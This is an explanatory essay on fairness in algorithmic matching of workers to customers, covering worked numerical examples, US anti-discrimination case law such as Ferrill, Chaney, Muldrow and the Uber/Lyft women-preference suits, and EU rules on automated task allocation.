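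Suppose two agents are equally good at sales, and one of them also speaks Spanish. Spanish calls have priority and take up 60% of the bilingual agent's time. Sales calls fill half of each agent's remaining time, so the bilingual agent spends 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of the time on sales calls and the other agent spends 50%. The two agents are routed differently only because of a skill that Spanish calls require. But if only sales earn commission and most bilingual agents are Hispanic, Hispanic agents will earn less.

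Dwork and Ilvento's remedy is to pick the task at random first and then apply that task's rule. If a coin toss decides which queue may use an agent at a given moment, each agent gets sales calls 25% of the time. However, the two agents' combined time on sales calls falls from 70% of one agent's day to 50%, and time on Spanish calls falls from 60% to 30%.

Repeated decisions can also widen a gap. Suppose one applicant's qualifications justify a 10% chance of an offer from each employer, and another's justify 5%. If both apply to five employers that decide independently, their chances of at least one offer are 41% and 23%. The gap grows from five percentage points at each employer to 18 overall.

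Correcting the totals for a group can still leave out some of its members. In Dwork and Ilvento's example, household-goods companies outbid a job advertiser for women's attention, especially that of new mothers. The job advertiser raises its bids for all women until it reaches equal shares of men and women. The extra adverts go to women without young children, and new mothers still don't see the advert. The advertiser may not be allowed to collect data on who is a parent, in which case it can't check whether this is happening.

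### Missing and mistaken group labels

Most of these methods require each person's group as an input when the software makes the assignment. Whether a call centre may lawfully use race or sex this way is a separate question. A call centre also usually has to estimate its callers' race, and the optimiser can then produce assignments that meet the constraint for the estimated groups but not for the real ones.

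Suppose the centre's labels are right for 80% of callers, and it reserves 25 strong agents for the 50 callers labelled B. Of those 50, 40 belong to group B and ten to group A. The pair scores draw on purchase records, so the software can still use them to identify the callers who gain ten points from a strong agent. It gives ten of the reserved agents to the mislabelled A callers and only 15 to B callers. The other 25 strong agents all go to correctly labelled A callers. Only 30% of B callers get strong agents, but the company's records show 50%, so an auditor who used the same labels would find nothing wrong.

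If the company chose at random among the callers with each label, the true share would return to 50%, but sales would fall to 21.25, the same as under random pairing. The company could instead reserve 35 of the 50 strong agents for callers labelled B. To arrive at 35, it would have to know how often the labels are wrong and for which callers.

One of Bleistein and colleagues' methods needs group labels only during training. It adjusts the cost of each pair until ordinary matching comes close to the target, then uses the adjusted costs to match new people whose groups are unknown. On new artificial data, the results were somewhat further from the target than in training but much closer than without the adjustment.

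Other rules don't need labels such as a caller's guessed race. A company could even out agents' commission over a month, as Sühr and colleagues did with drivers' income. This would help women who lose sales to customers' prejudice, but also agents who sell less because they put in less effort. The company could also promise every caller at least a 25% chance of a strong agent. In the strong-agent example, this reduces sales by 2.8%, though A callers would still get strong agents three times as often as B callers.

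## What the law says about choosing who serves whom

In the autumn of 1994, Shirley Ferrill, who is Black, worked for a telemarketing company called the Parker Group, phoning Alabama voters to get them to the polls, mostly for Jim Folsom's campaign for governor. The company gave her only Black voters to call, while white colleagues called white voters. In *Ferrill v. The Parker Group Inc* (1999), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held the company liable for race discrimination, although the trial judge had found no evidence of hostility towards Black people.

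*Ferrill v. Parker Group, Inc* (1997), from the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama, describes a company that matched callers and voters by race on the theory that voters would respond better to voices like their own. It did this only when a client asked, for about a tenth of its get-out-the-vote calls. The two groups of callers read different scripts and sat in separate rooms, which made them easier to supervise.

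Ferrill couldn't use Title VII because a temp agency, not the Parker Group, employed her. She sued under section 1981, an 1866 federal law that gives everyone the same right to make and enforce contracts as white citizens. Section 1981 covers only intentional discrimination, so the company argued that it couldn't be liable without ill will. The appeals court held that a company discriminates intentionally if it bases a decision on race, with or without animosity, and the Parker Group had admitted assigning the calls by race.

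None of the usual defences helped the Parker Group. Title VII lets an employer choose by sex, religion or national origin where the trait is reasonably necessary to the business, but Congress left race off that list. Business necessity is a defence only for neutral rules. Employers may sometimes treat people differently to remedy past discrimination, but the Parker Group was acting only on an assumption that Black voters respond to Black callers. Ferrill kept the $500 the jury had awarded her for the harm, which included humiliation, but lost $4,000 in punitive damages because the company had shown no malice.

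Neither court asked whether race-matched calls brought out more voters. Because no defence was available, the company would have been liable even with data proving that they did. The district judge accepted that the rule might stop a theatre from hiring only Black actors to play Othello.

### Customers' preferences

An Indiana nursing home gave Brenda Chaney, a Black nursing assistant, a daily sheet noting that one resident "Prefers No Black CNAs". Chaney once found that resident on the floor, too weak to stand, and had to search the building for a white colleague. The home said it was respecting residents' legal right to choose their carers.

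In *Chaney v. Plainfield Healthcare Center* (2010), the Seventh Circuit held that satisfying customers' racial preferences doesn't excuse a company for treating employees differently by race. State law might let a nursing home resident hire a white aide at her own expense, but the home couldn't assign its own staff by race to please her.

The exception for sex is narrow. Courts have let hospitals and care homes assign staff by sex where patients have to undress, which the Seventh Circuit compared to having separate changing rooms. Sales calls don't raise the same privacy concern. The travel agency's customers bought half as often when agents used women's names, but an American employer with those customers couldn't assign them to men in order to sell more.

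### How much harm a worker has to show

Until 2024 many appeals courts also required workers to prove that a discriminatory assignment had done them significant harm. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), ruling that a worker must show some harm to a term or condition of employment, but that the harm needn't be significant. Jatonya Muldrow, a police sergeant, said her department had moved her out of its intelligence division because she was a woman. The new commander had replaced her with a man. She kept her rank and pay but lost her regular hours, her take-home car and her work with senior officials.

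Justice Kavanaugh would have gone further than the majority. According to the employment law firm Constangy's *“Significant harm” not needed for discriminatory transfer claim, SCOTUS says*, his view was that "The discrimination is harm." If a call centre separated agents and callers by race but kept pay and workloads equal, the separation would be enough for a discrimination claim under Kavanaugh's view, while under the majority's an agent would have to point to something that got worse.

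Some complaints about assignments still fail. Bloomberg Law's *Circuit Courts Develop Broader Standard for Workplace Bias Harm* (2024) describes the losing cases of a Learjet mechanic who said he got the unpleasant jobs, such as cleaning fuel tanks, because of his race, and a MetLife executive who got administrative tasks as the company's only female vice president. But a Social Security manager whose agency moved her to a job without staff to supervise won a new hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reassigned SSA Worker's Bias Suit Revived Under New SCOTUS Test* (2025).

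An agent whose sales rate drops from 20% to 19% because of the calls she gets has probably suffered "some harm", but she would have trouble proving it alone. If she takes 700 calls a month and the software is on 80% of the time, comparing her sales rate with it on and off would require more than nine years of calls. Fifty agents with the same loss could pool their calls and show it in a little over two months.

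### Software that uses only proxies

*Muldrow* reduces the harm a worker has to show, but a worker claiming disparate treatment still has to show that someone chose by race or sex. Suppose the Parker Group had used pairing software trained on phone numbers, caller IDs and which callers persuaded which voters, but not on race. The software could have given Ferrill the same list of Black voters. She would then have lost, because showing that a neutral practice harms one group isn't enough under section 1981.

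Proof that the company knew about the effect wouldn't necessarily help her either. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for military veterans, the Supreme Court held that adopting a policy because of its effect on a group is intentional discrimination, but adopting it despite that effect is not. Afiniti's inventors wrote in 2008 that an area code could stand in for ethnicity, but this would help a plaintiff only if someone had chosen the area code for that reason.

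| Person who loses out | If the company assigns by race | If the software uses only proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Employed agent | Title VII and section 1981 | Title VII, on a disparate-impact claim |
| Driver working as a contractor | Section 1981 | Neither law |
| Caller or rider | Section 1981 | Neither law |

Section 1981 doesn't cover sex, so a woman who drives as a contractor has to rely on state law. For employed agents, disparate impact under Title VII is the main federal remedy against proxies, but the federal government has largely stopped enforcing it. After the executive order of April 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved that September to close complaints based only on disparate impact. In December 2025 the Justice Department withdrew its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive its funding. In its 2026 opinion, the Office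 of Legal Counsel interpreted Title VII more narrowly.

The statute hasn't changed. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, the Office of Legal Counsel's opinions don't bind judges, and workers can still sue on their own. State laws, including California's, also remain. But the commission could demand a company's records during an investigation, before anyone had gone to court. A worker who sues alone has to make a plausible case before getting those records, and with pairing software, only the company and its supplier hold the evidence.

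### Corrections that use race

A company that finds a racial gap in its pairings may break the law by using race to close it. In 2017, ambulance captains in Cleveland, Ohio, chose their shifts for the next year by seniority, and one day shift ended up with three captains, all of them Black. The commissioner replaced one of them, Reginald Anderson, with a white captain to "diversify" the shift. When the captains chose again and the result was another all-Black day shift, she moved Anderson to nights. In *Threat v. City of Cleveland* (2021), the Sixth Circuit held that this was race discrimination because the city had used Anderson's race to decide when and with whom he worked.

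A rule that limits same-race pairs to the share expected by chance would treat call-centre agents similarly thousands of times a day. Reserving strong agents for Black callers would raise the same problem for callers, since section 1981 protects white customers too. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that workers from majority groups don't face a higher burden of proof under Title VII.

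In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court allowed employers to make race-based corrections if they have strong evidence that they would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. New Haven, Connecticut, had thrown out the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and the justices ruled that the city lacked such evidence. If the Office of Legal Counsel's reading of Title VII prevails, fewer employers will face that liability, so fewer will be able to use it to justify a correction.

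The same ruling lets employers consider, while they design a test, whether it will be fair to every group. By analogy, a company is probably safer changing what its software predicts, or removing an input, than overriding individual assignments by race. It's unclear when the design stage ends for software that retrains every night. The safest corrections treat everyone alike. For example, a company could even out commission among all agents or promise every caller the same minimum chance of reaching a strong agent. Counting results by race to look for a gap is legally different from assigning calls by race.

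### Women who ask for women drivers

Uber and Lyft openly use sex in some of their matching. In 2023, Lyft launched Women+ Connect, which gives priority to matches between women and nonbinary riders and drivers. Uber's version, Women Preferences, lets a woman request a woman driver, book one in advance or set a standing preference that raises her chances of getting one, according to AP's *Uber's women-only option goes nationwide in the US*. Women drivers can ask for women riders. Men can't use either setting.

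In November 2025 two male drivers sued Uber in San Francisco over a feature that lets women passengers ask for women drivers, and two others sued Lyft. The suit against Uber relies on California's Unruh Act, which bans sex discrimination by businesses. In *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Unruh Civil Rights Act*, Almond and Ruud (2025) argue that women, who are a fifth of Uber's drivers, can be matched with any passenger, while men can be matched only with the half who are male. They also argue that the feature reinforces a stereotype of men as dangerous, and that good motives are no defence under the act. They cite press reports of a trial in which internal documents showed that Uber had considered the legal risk before launching the feature in the United States.

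The claim that men lose half of the market is true only if every woman insists on a woman driver. The number of trips men lose also depends on how the software assigns the other passengers. Suppose 100 passengers an hour request rides, and 100 drivers, 20 of them women, each have time for two trips. If passengers can't choose a woman driver, each driver averages one trip. If 20 passengers insist on a woman and the software spreads the other 80 trips evenly over all the drivers, women average 1.8 trips and men 0.8, a fifth fewer than before. If the software counts the requested trips towards the women's share, everyone still averages one trip, and the option changes only who rides with whom.

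Uber replied that the feature "serves a strong and recognized public policy interest in enhancing safety" and that women had long asked for it. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Men Suing Uber, Lyft Over Women’s Safety Feature Bet on Novel Claim* (2026) expected the cases to depend on whether a less restrictive measure could protect women equally well. One scholar suggested background checks and better complaint systems. The drivers could also have cited S-RAD, Uber's risk-scoring software, which doesn't use the driver's sex, according to Uber's witness. But a risk score doesn't let a woman choose, and women told Uber that having the choice would make them feel more comfortable.

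Uber also faces the opposite accusation. In the lawsuits over sexual assaults, passengers have alleged that Uber was negligent because it knew that matching women with women would reduce assaults and didn't do it. "I don't think both things can be true," one employment lawyer told Bloomberg Government.

Drivers' status was also disputed. Proposition 22, a measure California voters approved in 2020, made app-based drivers contractors, so workplace discrimination laws don't cover them. It gave them a remedy through the Unruh Act, but the measure's wording refers to refusing a contract, ending one or shutting a driver out of the app. The companies could argue that sending male drivers fewer trips is none of these.

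No judge ruled on these claims. In May 2026 Judge Jeffrey Ross ordered the drivers into arbitration because of the contracts they had accepted with the companies. In arbitration a private arbitrator hears each dispute separately, so the drivers could no longer seek money for the whole group. They asked Ross to dismiss the suits without prejudice, which leaves them free to sue again. The Daily Journal's *Uber, Lyft male discrimination proposed class actions dismissed* (2026) reported the dismissals on 1 September.

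The order greatly reduced what the companies stood to lose. The complaint against Uber sought at least $4,000 for each man, or $320 million for its lower estimate of 80,000 drivers. Arbitration can also prevent a case over hidden sorting, because one driver's trips rarely show a pattern that is clear across thousands of drivers. The contracts also apply to race claims. HCAMag's *Uber wins arbitration order in driver's race discrimination case* describes a driver who sued after Uber closed his account. His contract had given him 30 days to opt out of arbitration by email, and he hadn't done so.

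Kim (2026) reported in *Uber's Safety Program For Women Biased, Male Riders Say* that male passengers had also filed a proposed class action in California on 6 April, arguing that priority for women discriminates against them. Men can't request a driver of their own sex, and they may wait longer if women drivers are busy with requested trips.

### Automated assignment in Europe

European equality law still protects both customers and workers from neutral rules that put one group at a disadvantage without good justification. The Dutch and French decisions on Meta's job adverts relied on this protection. Workers can also challenge an automated assignment without showing that it harms any group. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made by software alone that significantly affect a person. When the article allows such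 a decision because a contract requires it, the person can still ask for a human to review the decision.

Drivers went to court in Amsterdam over whether choosing who gets a trip is a decision of that kind. In March 2021 the district court ruled that they hadn't shown that Uber's automated matching affected them significantly. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed and ordered Uber to explain how it allocates trips and sets pay. In a separate ruling that day, it found that Uber had closed drivers' accounts with almost no human involvement. *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a Worker Info Exchange International page recruiting drivers for a new case, refers to a 2023 victory over "robo-firing".

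The group has now filed that case at the Amsterdam District Court for drivers in seven countries, including the UK, Germany and Poland. It argues that both Uber's pay system and its allocation of trips break Article 22, and says Uber has moved from simple matching by location and arrival time to a much more complex method. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports that economists commissioned by the group estimated that affected UK drivers had lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. That estimate covers the effect of the new pay system, not of trip allocation. The case isn't about race or sex, but if the court makes Uber disclose how it allocates trips, drivers will have better evidence for a discrimination claim.

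The EU's AI Act treats some pairing software as high-risk, including systems that allocate tasks to workers "based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". Software that scores each agent on past calls fits that description, while dispatch software that considers only distance probably doesn't. Suppliers of high-risk systems will have to check their training data for bias, keep logs and make human oversight possible, and employers will have to tell workers that they use such a system. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The category is about managing workers, so longer waits for some riders wouldn't make dispatch software high-risk.

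The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers ride-hailing drivers whether or not they are employees. Platforms have to tell drivers the main factors their automated systems use to assign work. At least every two years, platforms also have to evaluate how the systems' decisions affect drivers, including whether drivers are treated equally. Platforms may not use those systems to infer a worker's ethnic origin. It isn't clear whether a platform could still estimate its drivers' ethnicity from their names to check its own dispatch for bias.
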